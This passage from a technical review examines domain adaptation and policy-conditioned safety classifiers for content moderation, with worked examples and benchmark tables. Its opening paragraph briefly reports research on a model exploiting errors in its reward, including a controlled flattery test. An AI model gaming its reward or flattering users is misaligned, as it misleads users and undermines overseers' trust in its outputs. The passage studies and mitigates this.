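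The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the current one. Dandapanthula and colleagues say a developer usually can't verify this. In their experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of flattery, correcting the reward with envelope samples reduced exploitation of its errors, but correcting it with samples from the original model did not.

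## How removing domain information removes the signal

Gradient reversal and DIAL train an encoder to remove information about which domain a text came from. This is safe only if the verdict doesn't depend on the information removed, which can't be checked with unlabelled target text. In some small examples, an encoder aligns two domains perfectly and the source error is zero, yet every target verdict is wrong. Real networks fail in a related way when violations are more common in one domain than in the other. Several methods try to prevent this, but each requires an assumption about the target domain.

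### Perfect alignment, wrong verdicts

The easiest way to make two domains indistinguishable is to discard all the information in their messages. If an encoder maps every message to the number 7, the encoded source and target have the same distribution, so any measure of the distance between them is zero and a domain classifier does no better than chance. The task head must then give every message the same label. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) begin with this example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They concede that training would normally avoid such an encoder, because it also makes the source error high, but they then construct a case in which the source error and the distance are both zero.

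Suppose each input is a single number $x$. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A single rule gives the right verdict in both domains: 1 if $x$ is between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise. If the encoder computes $z = x + 1$ for source inputs and $z = x - 1$ for target inputs, the two domains are perfectly aligned, because both fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly.

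| Domain | Input $x$ | Right verdict | Representation $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Target | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Source | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

At $z = 0.25$ the source input should get 0 and the target input should get 1, but the task head sees the same number for both. The same conflict occurs at every other value of $z$. Whatever verdict the head gives at a point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every possible head

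$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T = 1$$

A head with no source error gets every target input wrong. A threshold learned on the original source inputs ("1 if $x$ is above −0.5") would have been right about half of the target inputs.

The Ben-David bound still holds here, but it is useless because the slide raises its last term, the lowest joint error $\beta$, from 0 to 1.

If the encoder flips the target instead of sliding it, with $z = 2 - x$, then 1.25 goes to 0.75 and 1.75 goes to 0.25, and every target input lands among source inputs with the same verdict. The slide and the flip both give zero source error and zero distance, but the target error is 1 for the slide and 0 for the flip. A developer would need target verdicts to tell which one the encoder has learned.

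In this example the encoder moves the inputs around. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that merely choosing which features to keep can do the same damage. Their inputs have two features, each between −1 and 1, and only the second one determines the verdict. To put it in terms of conduct, let the features be a message's length, compared with the average, and its hostility. A message is a violation if its hostility is above zero. In the source, all the hostile messages are short and all the friendly ones are long. In the target, the hostile messages are long and the friendly ones are short. Suppose the encoder can keep only one feature:

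| Feature kept | Distance between domains | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Half the messages in each domain are short and half are hostile, so neither feature alone identifies the domain. In the source domain, the rule "short messages are violations" works as well as "hostile messages are violations". DIAL's fruit and vegetable example has the same problem.

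The example meets two conditions that developers might expect to be enough. The rule for violations is the same in both domains (pure covariate shift), and an invariant representation with perfect verdicts exists. Johansson and colleagues point out that no method could choose correctly from these data without an outside assumption. Here that assumption could be as simple as "length is not a reason for a verdict".

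### What compression does to the labelling rule

Even when the domains differ only by covariate shift, an encoder can make their labelling rules differ by giving different inputs the same representation. If $\phi$ is the encoder, the probability of a verdict given a representation $z$ in the target is

$$p_T(y \mid z) = \frac{\int_{\phi(x)=z} p(y \mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dx}{\int_{\phi(x)=z} p_T(x)\,dx}$$

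This is the average of $p(y \mid x)$ over all the inputs that the encoder has merged into $z$, weighted by how common each input is in the target. The source average uses the same $p(y \mid x)$ but the source's weights, so it can differ.

Suppose two platforms both prohibit hostile swearing and allow friendly swearing. On the source platform, 80% of messages with swearing are hostile, compared with 25% on the target platform. An encoder that records only whether a message contains swearing represents both kinds identically, so the probability of a violation given the representation of swearing is 0.80 on the source platform and 0.25 on the target. The encoder has turned covariate shift in the messages into concept shift in the representation, although neither platform has changed its rules.

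The lowest joint error also rises, from 0 to .95. With the original messages, one rule makes no errors on either platform. With the compressed representation, flagging all swearing gives error rates of .20 and .75 on these messages, and flagging none of it gives .80 and .25.

Johansson and colleagues prove that the lowest joint error can never fall when an encoder discards information. Every classifier that works from the representation is also a classifier of the original inputs, so compression can only shrink the set of available classifiers. The lowest joint error over a smaller set is the same or higher, while the Ben-David distance, which is a maximum over pairs from that set, is the same or lower. A developer can observe the fall in distance but not any rise in joint error. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe the result as "invariance hurts adaptability".

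An invertible encoder loses no signal, because every input can be recovered from its output. Merging inputs is also harmless when they deserve the same verdict. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising an encoder when its input is hard to reconstruct, and DAMF does this. The penalty has to be a compromise, because an encoder that preserves everything also preserves whatever distinguishes the domains.

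Domain-adversarial training may lose less information in practice than these examples suggest. Johansson and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and adapted them to target sets with more and more of the ten digits removed. Target error rose steadily as digits were removed. They then froze each representation and trained a new task head on it using target labels. The new heads were almost as accurate as networks trained entirely on target labels, so the representations still contained the information needed to recognise the target digits. The original heads had failed because target digits lay where they had learned to expect other digits. Recognising digits is an easy task, and an encoder might lose more information from subtle text, but the result suggests that a developer with some target labels could often fix the head without retraining the encoder.

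### How different base rates force errors

A lucky developer might get the flip instead of the slide, or the hostility feature instead of the length feature, but luck doesn't help when the share of violations differs between the domains.

Suppose 10% of messages in the source are violations and 40% in the target. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any task head flags the same share of messages in both. Call that share $q$. In the source, a model that flags more than 10% must flag some harmless messages, and one that flags less must miss some violations, so its error rate is at least $|q - .10|$. In the target it is at least $|q - .40|$. Therefore

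$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \;\geq\; |q - .10| + |q - .40| \;\geq\; .30$$

| Share flagged in both domains | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0 | .30 |
| .25 | .15 | .15 |
| .40 | .30 | 0 |

Training uses only source verdicts, so it pushes the model towards the first row. Of 1,000 target messages, 400 are violations and the model flags 100. Even if all 100 are violations, it misses the other 300, which gives a recall of .25. To make the two distributions match, the encoder has to place those 300 violations where harmless source messages lie. If 40% of source messages and 10% of target messages were violations, at least three quarters of the target messages the model flagged would be harmless.

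In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove that in the first row's case, with exact alignment and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the two shares. A perfect classifier of the original messages may still exist, in which case the alignment causes all of the lost accuracy.

Alignment is rarely exact. Let $t$ be the total variation distance between the source and target distributions of representations, which is the largest difference in the share of inputs that fall in any one region. The shares of flagged messages can then differ by at most $t$, so the minimum joint error becomes $.30 - t$.

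Zhao and colleagues give a more general lower bound using a different distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$ is the average under $P$ of the logarithm of $P/M$. With logarithms to base 2 the divergence runs from 0 to 1, and its square root is a proper distance. Let $d_Y$ be this distance between the source and target distributions of right verdicts, and $d_Z$ the same distance between their distributions of representations. If $d_Y \geq d_Z$, then for every task head

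$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

The proof goes from the right verdicts in the source to the right verdicts in the target by way of the model's predictions. The distance between right and predicted verdicts within a domain is at most the square root of the error there. The predictions in the two domains are no further apart than the representations, because the head computes them from the representations. Adding these up gives

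$$d_Y \;\leq\; d_Z + \sqrt{\epsilon_S} + \sqrt{\epsilon_T}$$

and the theorem follows because $(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b})^2$ is at most $2(a+b)$.

For shares of 10% and 40%, the divergence between the verdicts is .091. With exact alignment, the theorem's lower bound on the joint error is half the divergence, or .046. The direct argument gives .30, over six times as much. For two classes and exact alignment, the direct argument's bound is always at least twice as large, because the divergence is never larger than the difference between the shares. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest. A low bound from the theorem doesn't show that the joint error is low. In the sliding example, the theorem gives 0 because half the verdicts are 1 in both domains, but the true joint error is 1.

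Trained networks can come very close to the accuracy limit that alignment imposes when class proportions differ between source and target. Wu and colleagues generated artificial data with two classes that were equally common in the source but made up 10% and 90% of the target. With exact alignment and no source errors, target accuracy can't exceed 60%. Domain-adversarial training averaged 59.1%, compared with 89.4% for the same network without adaptation. When the classes were equally common in the target too, adaptation raised accuracy above 99%.

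Bouvier and colleagues found a similar reversal with photographs of 31 kinds of office object. Domain-adversarial training raised average accuracy from about 76% to 82.2% on the standard data. When they repeated the source images in about half the classes five times, the same training lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 67.8%.

The damage can also appear late. Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy on four digit-recognition tasks rise for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly decline, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and have no reason to stop training.

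### What each repair assumes

| Repair | What training tries to match | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Class-reweighted alignment | The target and a source reweighted to the target's class shares | Each class looks alike in both domains once encoded, and the estimated shares are right |
| Class-conditional alignment | Each class with the same class in the other domain | The model's own verdicts on target inputs are mostly right |
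| Coverage | Target inputs only have to fall where there are source inputs | Each target case connects to source cases that have the same verdict |
| Weaker alignment | The two domains, but only roughly | Irrelevant differences disappear before useful ones |

The experiments behind these methods mostly use images of digits or household and office objects. They show whether a mechanism works, but the gains may be quite different in size for judgements of behaviour.

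### Reweighting the classes first

If 10% of source messages and 40% of target messages are violations, one way to correct the mismatch is to give each source violation a weight of 4 and each harmless source message a weight of 2/3. The reweighted source then has the same class shares as the target, so aligning the two no longer forces some violations to match harmless messages.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, base their method on this idea. Their assumption, generalized label shift, is that each class has the same distribution of representations in both domains:

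$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every verdict } y$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is hardly ever true of two platforms with different vocabularies. Generalized label shift assumes this only of the encoded inputs. The assumption still fails if the target has kinds of violation that the source lacks. For example, training an encoder where violations are mostly swearing does not teach it to group calmly worded sexism with them.

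When generalized label shift holds, the model's error rate on violations is the same in both domains, and so is its error rate on harmless messages. Each domain's overall error is a weighted average of those two rates, so it can't exceed the higher one, and the joint error is at most twice the higher rate. If the source error is at most .05 for each class, the joint error is at most .10 whatever the class shares are, whereas exact alignment without weights couldn't get it below .30. The constant encoder also satisfies generalized label shift, but the bound doesn't help there because the error on one of the classes is 1.

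The weights depend on the target's class shares, which the method estimates without target verdicts. Suppose the model flags 90% of violations and 5% of harmless messages in the source. Under generalized label shift it does the same in the target. If it flags 39% of target messages, the share of violations $\rho$ must satisfy

$$.90\rho + .05(1 - \rho) = .39$$

so $\rho = .40$. With more classes this becomes a set of equations, one for each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues re-estimate the weights after every pass through the data and average the new values with the old ones.

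The method can get stuck on wrong weights. All the weights start at 1. If the encoder fully aligns the domains with those weights and the source error is zero, the model flags 10% of target messages, the equations give a violation share of 10%, and the weights stay at 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove this in general: at zero source error, the equations return any weights under which the domains align perfectly, even if those weights are wrong. The method therefore depends on the weights improving before the encoder finishes aligning the domains. In the training run whose weights they plot, the weights moved steadily towards the true values but didn't quite reach them.

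Correct weights don't guarantee a correct alignment either. In the sliding example, the classes are equally common in both domains, so the correct weights are all 1 and weighting rules out neither the slide nor the flip. Tachet des Combes and colleagues rule this out with a clustering condition, which requires each class to occupy its own region of the representation and that region to be the same in both domains. Checking this condition requires target verdicts.

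The method beat ordinary domain-adversarial training on all 100 digit-recognition tasks tested, which had varying class shares. The average gain was 6.6 percentage points, and the gain grew with the difference in class shares. Using the true shares instead of estimates raised the average to 8.1 points. These figures use the best accuracy reached during training, which a developer without target labels couldn't identify. That choice probably favours ordinary domain-adversarial training, whose accuracy tends to fall later on.

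In another experiment, weighting the classes helped much more in the adversarial loss than in the loss on verdicts, where DAMF applies its weights. The researchers kept only 30% of the source images from half of the digit classes, and domain-adversarial training reached 83.2%. Balancing the classes in the loss on verdicts raised this to 84.5%. Applying the true class weights to the adversarial loss, which corrects what the adversary compares, raised it to 94.4%.

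### Aligning each class separately

Class-conditional alignment matches source violations with target violations, and harmless source messages with harmless target messages. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that, under label shift, a representation can align the domains both class by class and overall only if it has lost information that separates the classes.

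In the running example, violations make up 10% of source messages and 40% of target messages. Suppose each class has the same distribution in both domains, with 90% of violations and 5% of harmless messages in one region of the representation, and the model flags everything in that region. The region then contains 13.5% of source messages but 39% of target messages. An adversary would detect this difference, and training against it could remove the difference only by moving messages to the wrong side of the region's boundary.

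Luo and Ren also prove that an encoder can never correct label shift by itself, because changing how inputs are represented doesn't change how many of them are violations. With the 90% and 5% rates, the error is .055 in the source and .070 in the target. Weighting source violations by 4 and harmless source messages by 2/3 raises the source error to .070, equal to the target's. They show that reweighting always makes the two errors equal when the classes align and the weights are right, so a developer could then select models and thresholds on the reweighted source data. If the classes don't overlap in the representation, a perfect classifier exists for both domains without any weights.

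Some researchers argue that class-conditional alignment is necessary as well as sufficient, but their proof assumes that the domains differ at least as much in the proportion of each class as in their representations. Ordinary covariate shift usually violates this assumption. For example, a football forum and a politics forum may have the same proportion of bullying but very different messages. One rule can then work for both forums even if bullying looks different in each.

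Target inputs have no verdicts to sort them by, so conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN), a widely used method, use the model's own predictions instead. They multiply the representation $u$ by each predicted class probability, so for a message with a .9 probability of being a violation, the adversary receives $.9u$ and $.1u$. It can then compare messages with similar predicted verdicts.

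The minimum error of .30 still applies here, because perfectly aligning the adversary's input would also make the predicted shares equal. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend Zhao's lower bound to cover CDAN. On their reduced digit data, CDAN still did better than ordinary alignment, with 88.2% against 83.2%, and reached 93.2% with estimated class weights.

When the imbalance is extreme, the predictions can be too poor to help. Bouvier and colleagues trained on MNIST with only 5% of the images of the lower digits and adapted to USPS, another set of handwritten digits:

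| Method | With 5% of the lower digits | With all digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain-adversarial training | 34.5% | 90.7% |
| CDAN | 32.0% | 93.9% |
| CDAN with weights | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Bouvier and colleagues' method | 34.9% | 93.3% |
| Bouvier and colleagues' method with weights | 78.7% | 92.5% |

Bouvier and colleagues weight source examples using a second domain classifier, and the weights depend on the representation instead of the class. A source example counts for more if it resembles target examples. The weights helped a great deal under strong label shift and slightly reduced accuracy without it. Bouvier and colleagues had also expected gains on the standard datasets, which have some natural label shift, and they call the lack of gains there disappointing.

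### Requiring only coverage

Transfer requires much less than exact alignment. If a model's verdicts are reliable in every region where target messages fall, it doesn't matter that some regions hold a larger share of one domain's messages than of the other's. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which a common distance measure is smaller for two domains that only partly overlap than for two where the source covers the whole target. Training an encoder to minimise that distance would therefore favour partial overlap, which is worse for transfer.

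Wu and colleagues turn coverage into a training objective. Their encoder has to ensure only that no region is more than $c$ times as common in the target as in the source:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \leq c \quad \text{for every } z$$

Setting $c = 1$ requires exact alignment. If violations rise from 10% in the source to 40% in the target, a perfect classifier needs $c$ to be at least 4. Larger values allow more target error, because errors in a region that is rare in the source may count up to $c$ times as much in the target. In the best case, the theorem limits the target error to $c$ times the source error, so with $c = 4$ a source error of .02 allows a target error of .08.

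That best case assumes that a chain of similar target cases, all with the same right verdict, connects each target case to a region the source covers. The encoder's output must also change smoothly with its input, and the encoder must keep the source classes apart. It then can't map one end of the chain to the violations and the other to the harmless messages without a jump. A new type of scam might meet this condition if intermediate versions link it to a familiar one, but messages in a language that the source lacks might not. In the two-feature example, the original domains don't overlap, so no chain can reach the source, and the length feature would satisfy coverage.

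On the artificial data with 10% and 90% shares, a coverage method that discards some source examples from each comparison raised accuracy from 59.1% to 99.9%. The results on digits were less even. Here the source was MNIST, with all digits about equally common, and the target was USPS, either complete or restricted to half the digits:

| Method | Target has 0–4 only | Target has 5–9 only | Target has all digits |
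|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3% | 59.5% | 66.7% |
| Exact alignment | 50.0% | 28.2% | 78.5% |
| Coverage, $c = 2$ | 71.6% | 49.1% | 81.0% |
| Coverage, $c = 5$ | 81.0% | 60.8% | 82.0% |

Coverage avoided most of the harm from exact alignment. In the restricted targets, however, it beat no adaptation only with the larger $c$, and the margin was slim for the higher digits. In the other direction, from USPS to MNIST with all digits present, exact alignment reached 81.9% and the coverage methods between 58.5% and 78.8%. Wu and colleagues call the two approaches comparable when class shares don't change, but 58.5% seems too far below 81.9% for that description.

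Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, drop the limit $c$ and match only the supports, meaning the regions where each domain has any inputs at all. *CASUAL* (2023) combines this with conditional alignment by matching the support of each class. It includes a comparison of many methods under increasing label shift, some of which the table shows:

| Method | No added shift | Moderate shift | Strongest shift |
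|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary domain-adversarial training | 96.2% | 93.5% | 72.3% |
| Class-reweighted alignment | 97.5% | 90.4% | 73.3% |
| CDAN with class weights | 97.8% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Support alignment | 94.1% | 94.1% | 84.7% |
| CASUAL | 98.0% | 97.2% | 88.3% |

Reweighting gives almost no protection here, which conflicts with the large gains Tachet des Combes and colleagues measured. This may be because the weights are self-confirming, or because the competing methods were tuned less carefully. The support-based methods do much better, though the best result comes from the method the paper introduces.

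### Aligning less

The simplest change is to give the adversarial loss a small weight, as DIAL does, or to stop training early. But a small weight doesn't determine which differences between the domains the encoder removes. The encoder will first remove the differences that are easy to remove without much loss of source accuracy, and those could include a feature that matters only in the target domain.

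The base-rate argument gives a rough idea of how much domain information to remove. Suppose an ideal encoder has removed every difference between the domains except the share of violations, which is 10% in the source and 40% in the target. The best domain classifier would then label every violation "target" and every harmless message "source". With equal numbers of messages from each domain, it would be right about 40% of the target messages and 90% of the source messages, or 65% overall. If the adversary's accuracy falls well below 65%, that is a warning that the encoder has begun to hide violations. Accuracy of 65% does not show that the encoder has preserved them, since the adversary might be relying on some other difference between the domains.

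To use this figure, a developer needs to estimate the target's share of violations. If the true share is 40%, verdicts on 100 randomly chosen target messages would give an estimate within about ten percentage points of it, which is enough to rule out 10%. The developer could also use these verdicts to detect an alignment as bad as the slide, because the model would misjudge nearly all of the messages.

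## Judgements that depend on the setting

Aligning two domains makes sense only if the right verdict doesn't depend on which domain a message came from, and often it does. "I'm going to kill you" is ordinary talk between opponents in a shooting game, but in an office it could get someone dismissed. This is concept shift between communities, and the setting is itself a reason for the verdict. A model that can't tell the settings apart has to give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one. The alternative is to keep the setting $d$ as an input and learn $p(y \mid x, d)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$.

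### A threat made in jest

In an invented example, 95% of game-chat raters accept a certain joking threat, but only 20% of workplace raters do, and the threat appears equally often in both settings. A verdict counts as an error if a randomly chosen rater from that setting would disagree with it.

| Rule | Error in game chat | Error in the workplace | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |
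| Always "unacceptable" | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| "Acceptable" in game chat only | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

Choosing between the two verdicts at random gives an error between 42.5% and 57.5%, so a model that doesn't know the setting can't get below 42.5%, however much data it has. Knowing the setting lowers the error to 12.5%, which comes from disagreement within each setting.

Knowing the setting seems to help less when most messages come from one setting. If 90% of the messages come from game chat, the blind model is wrong in 12.5% of cases and the informed model in 6.5%. But in the workplace, the blind model's verdict still contradicts 80% of raters, so a developer needs to measure errors in each setting separately.

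A model without a label for the setting may still infer it from the conversation, for instance from mentions of respawning or quarterly targets. If $q$ is the probability that a message comes from game chat, "acceptable" is the better verdict when $.95q + .20(1-q)$ is above one half, which happens when $q$ is above .4. Even a rough estimate of $q$ therefore helps. Domain-adversarial training removes the clues needed for that estimate, so here it can do worse than ordinary training.

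### How far verdicts differ

Services write conflicting rules because their purposes differ. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 28 policies for judging images. Each policy covers one type of risk in one type of setting, such as journalism, gaming, medical education or a service for families. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity in a medical or educational context, while a family policy forbids it altogether. Of the 265 images in the test, 262 are acceptable under some sets of policies and unacceptable under others. The researchers favoured images near the policies' boundaries, so this result shows that conflicts are easy to find, but not how common they are.

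In *Unified Game Moderation*, a study from the games company Ubisoft, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) wanted to reuse 15 public toxicity datasets in languages other than English, but each defined toxicity differently. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge every post again using Ubisoft's categories, and kept only the posts on which it agreed with the original annotators about whether the post was toxic. They discarded between 10% and 69% of each dataset. The loss was greatest for the German dataset HASOC, where the published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini flagged over three quarters of the posts that the annotators had considered harmless.

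Different definitions are only part of the reason, because GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes. Its weighted F1 was about 85% on Ubisoft's own messages, even though these were clear cases on which three annotators had agreed. The filter removes the posts on which definitions conflict, so a model trained on the rest sees few examples of the differences it would need to learn.

Neither study measures how often two communities disagree about the same message. That would require showing members of both communities the message in the same surrounding conversation and asking them the same question about it.

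### Giving the model the setting

The simplest method adds a number to the score for each setting. With a representation $u$ and weights $w$, the score is

$$\text{score} = w^\top u + b_d$$

The offset $b_d$ makes the model stricter or more lenient throughout setting $d$, but it can't change how the model ranks two messages within that setting. This is enough to correct label shift, but if bluntness is a virtue on a forum for writers and a fault on a forum for the bereaved, the weight on bluntness has to change sign, which an offset can't do. A separate head for each community, with its own weights $w_d$, allows this.

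Separate heads need enough verdicts from every community. The standard small BERT model represents a text with 768 features, so 50 verdicts can't reliably determine a community's weights. One compromise is to set community $d$'s weights to $w_d = w + \delta_d$, where $w$ is shared by all communities, and penalise large values of $\delta_d$. A community's weights then move away from the shared ones only where its verdicts provide enough evidence.

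Annotator-specific heads do the same for individual raters. In the workplace example, they could learn which 20% of raters accept the joke, while those raters can't be identified from a label for the setting. This helps predict what a particular person will find offensive. But a moderator must either delete the message or leave it up, so somebody still has to decide how to combine the raters' predicted verdicts. A new rater also has no head until they have labelled some examples.

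A third method starts the input with a special token that names the setting. The model learns a vector for this token during training. The token can influence how the model represents every other word, whereas DAMF's domain vector reaches only the task head.

Yang and colleagues tried this with ToxBuster, Ubisoft's BERT-based model for detecting toxic chat, on two games from different genres. They call the method soft prompting. The table gives macro-F1, in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

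| Training | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each game | 42.84 | 38.80 | 40.82 |
| One model, mixed data | 45.10 | 39.87 | 42.48 |
| One model, mixed data, then more training on game 1 | 46.32 | 40.37 | 43.35 |
| One model with a game token | 45.39 | 40.94 | 43.16 |
| The same model, told "game unknown" | 45.24 | 40.82 | 43.03 |

Most of the improvement over separate models comes from pooling the data. The token adds another 0.7 points, which is less than the variation of about one point between runs. The token's position matters at least as much, since placing it between the earlier chat and the current line lowers the average to 41.84.

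Replacing the right token with "game unknown", which was absent from the training data, lowers performance by only 0.1 points, so the model seems to make little use of the token. The two games may have similar norms, or the chat may already reveal which game it comes from. It would be useful to test whether the wrong token changes the model's verdicts, but Yang and colleagues don't report doing so. Their results are good evidence that one model can serve two games, which is cheaper than maintaining two, but they provide little evidence about whether a token can handle norms that conflict.

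### Classifiers that read a written policy

Unlike a token, a written policy can describe a setting that was not in the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a policy and a text as input and produce a verdict with the reasoning behind it. A conventional safety classifier learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so the developer must retrain it when the rules change. With OpenAI's models, a gaming forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day.

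OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The tool needs a lot of computation, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the tool examines.

Putting a policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will use it. If every training example of a given kind has the same label, the model can learn the label from the content and ignore the policy. Zentropi, which makes content-labelling models, tries to prevent this by training on conflicting labels. According to *CoPE-B-A4B*, its documentation for one of these models, the training policies range from permissive to strict on each topic, and the right label changes with the policy.

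Song and colleagues build the conflict into the loss. They take an image $x$, a set of policies $B^+$ that forbids it and a set $B^-$ that permits it. If $s$ is the model's score for "violation", the loss on this pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(x,B^+) - s(x,B^-)\,]\big)$$

where $m$ is the smallest acceptable gap. With $m = 1$, scores of 2.0 and 1.4 give a loss of 0.4, and any gap of at least 1 gives no loss. A model that ignores the policy gives both inputs the same score, so its loss is 1 on every pair. Training also shuffles the order and names of the policies so that the model can't rely on their position.

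Three vision-language models list facts about each image in these pairs, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a program, rather than a person, produces the label by applying the policy to the majority answer. Balagopalan and colleagues found that a similar method using human annotators' factual answers labelled too many cases as violations. Here, people who judged the test images under the written policies agreed with the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

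Some norms are hard to write down. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the model and its prompt fixed and adapts to a new policy by changing a library of decided cases. Moderators can then record how they treat a borderline joke without first finding a general rule for it.

### Policies the model hasn't seen

Developers report encouraging results, but they don't always test new policies. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy in the prompt. The general model it was built from scored 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each prompt contained or whether they were used in training. If there were ten and errors were independent, the larger model would be about 93% accurate on each. OpenAI also reports that a classifier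 trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

Zentropi tests on new policies and states that its test set shares no policy or content text with the training set. Both sets come from the same internal dataset, though, so a new policy could still closely resemble an old one. *CoPE* (2025) reports that, across seven kinds of harm, an earlier model was at least as accurate as frontier models about a hundred times larger.

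Song and colleagues separate policies from the families used in training from policies they held out. Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when a model changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes for the same image. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Shift score, familiar policies | Shift score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
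| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 55.8 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | | |

A model that gives an image the same verdict under every policy would get about half the cases right and have a shift score of zero. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, comes close to this. So does SafeGuard-VL, even though *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced it to handle changing policies.

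PolicyShiftGuard loses 16 points of accuracy on the held-out policies, while people do slightly better on them than on the others, so the held-out policies don't seem to be harder. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training, is more accurate on the held-out policies, although PolicyShiftGuard changes its verdict correctly more often. Training on pairs evidently made PolicyShiftGuard's verdicts respond to the policy, but its ability to apply policies transferred only partly to the held-out ones.

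Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, tested a model from the Chinese financial company Ant Group on content whose status changed when the rules did. The table compares its accuracy with that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model:

| Under the usual rules | Under the rules in force | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | 52% | 76% |
| Allowed | Allowed | 94% | 92% |
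| Forbidden | Allowed | 74% | 72% |
| Allowed | Forbidden | 38% | 57% |
| Average | | 65% | 74% |

All of SingGuard's gains are on content that it should flag, and it does slightly worse on content that it should allow. Part of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more content overall, although the losses are small enough to suggest that it also follows the rules better. It still misses 43% of newly forbidden content. These results come from its slow mode, which checks each rule in turn and takes about seven seconds per case. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when its first answer is uncertain, has nearly the same average accuracy and takes 0.67 seconds.

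The hardest test comes from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in an invented vocabulary, so that a model can't fall back on familiar ideas of harm. A model must name exactly the rules that the conversation violates:

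| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

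Exact agreement is a strict standard. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's 54% on 16 rules would mean about 96% accuracy on each rule. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the answer key, which Zhang and colleagues derived from the votes of other language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the key just over 90% of the time.

The second column is probably the most relevant to real policies, which have many exceptions but seldom use invented terms. OpenAI's model almost never gets these policies completely right when it reads them whole, but reaches 42.3% when it judges one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. It can evidently apply many of the rules but struggles to work out which exceptions affect which rules. Zhang and colleagues also found that models react to surface cues. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot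 for making a forbidden claim when the chatbot had only denied the claim or attributed it to someone else.

DynaGuard's low scores contrast with its developers' account. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes the model as the only one that could handle unseen policies in one test, but those "policies" were instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. A model that can check whether an answer follows such instructions may not be able to apply safety rules.

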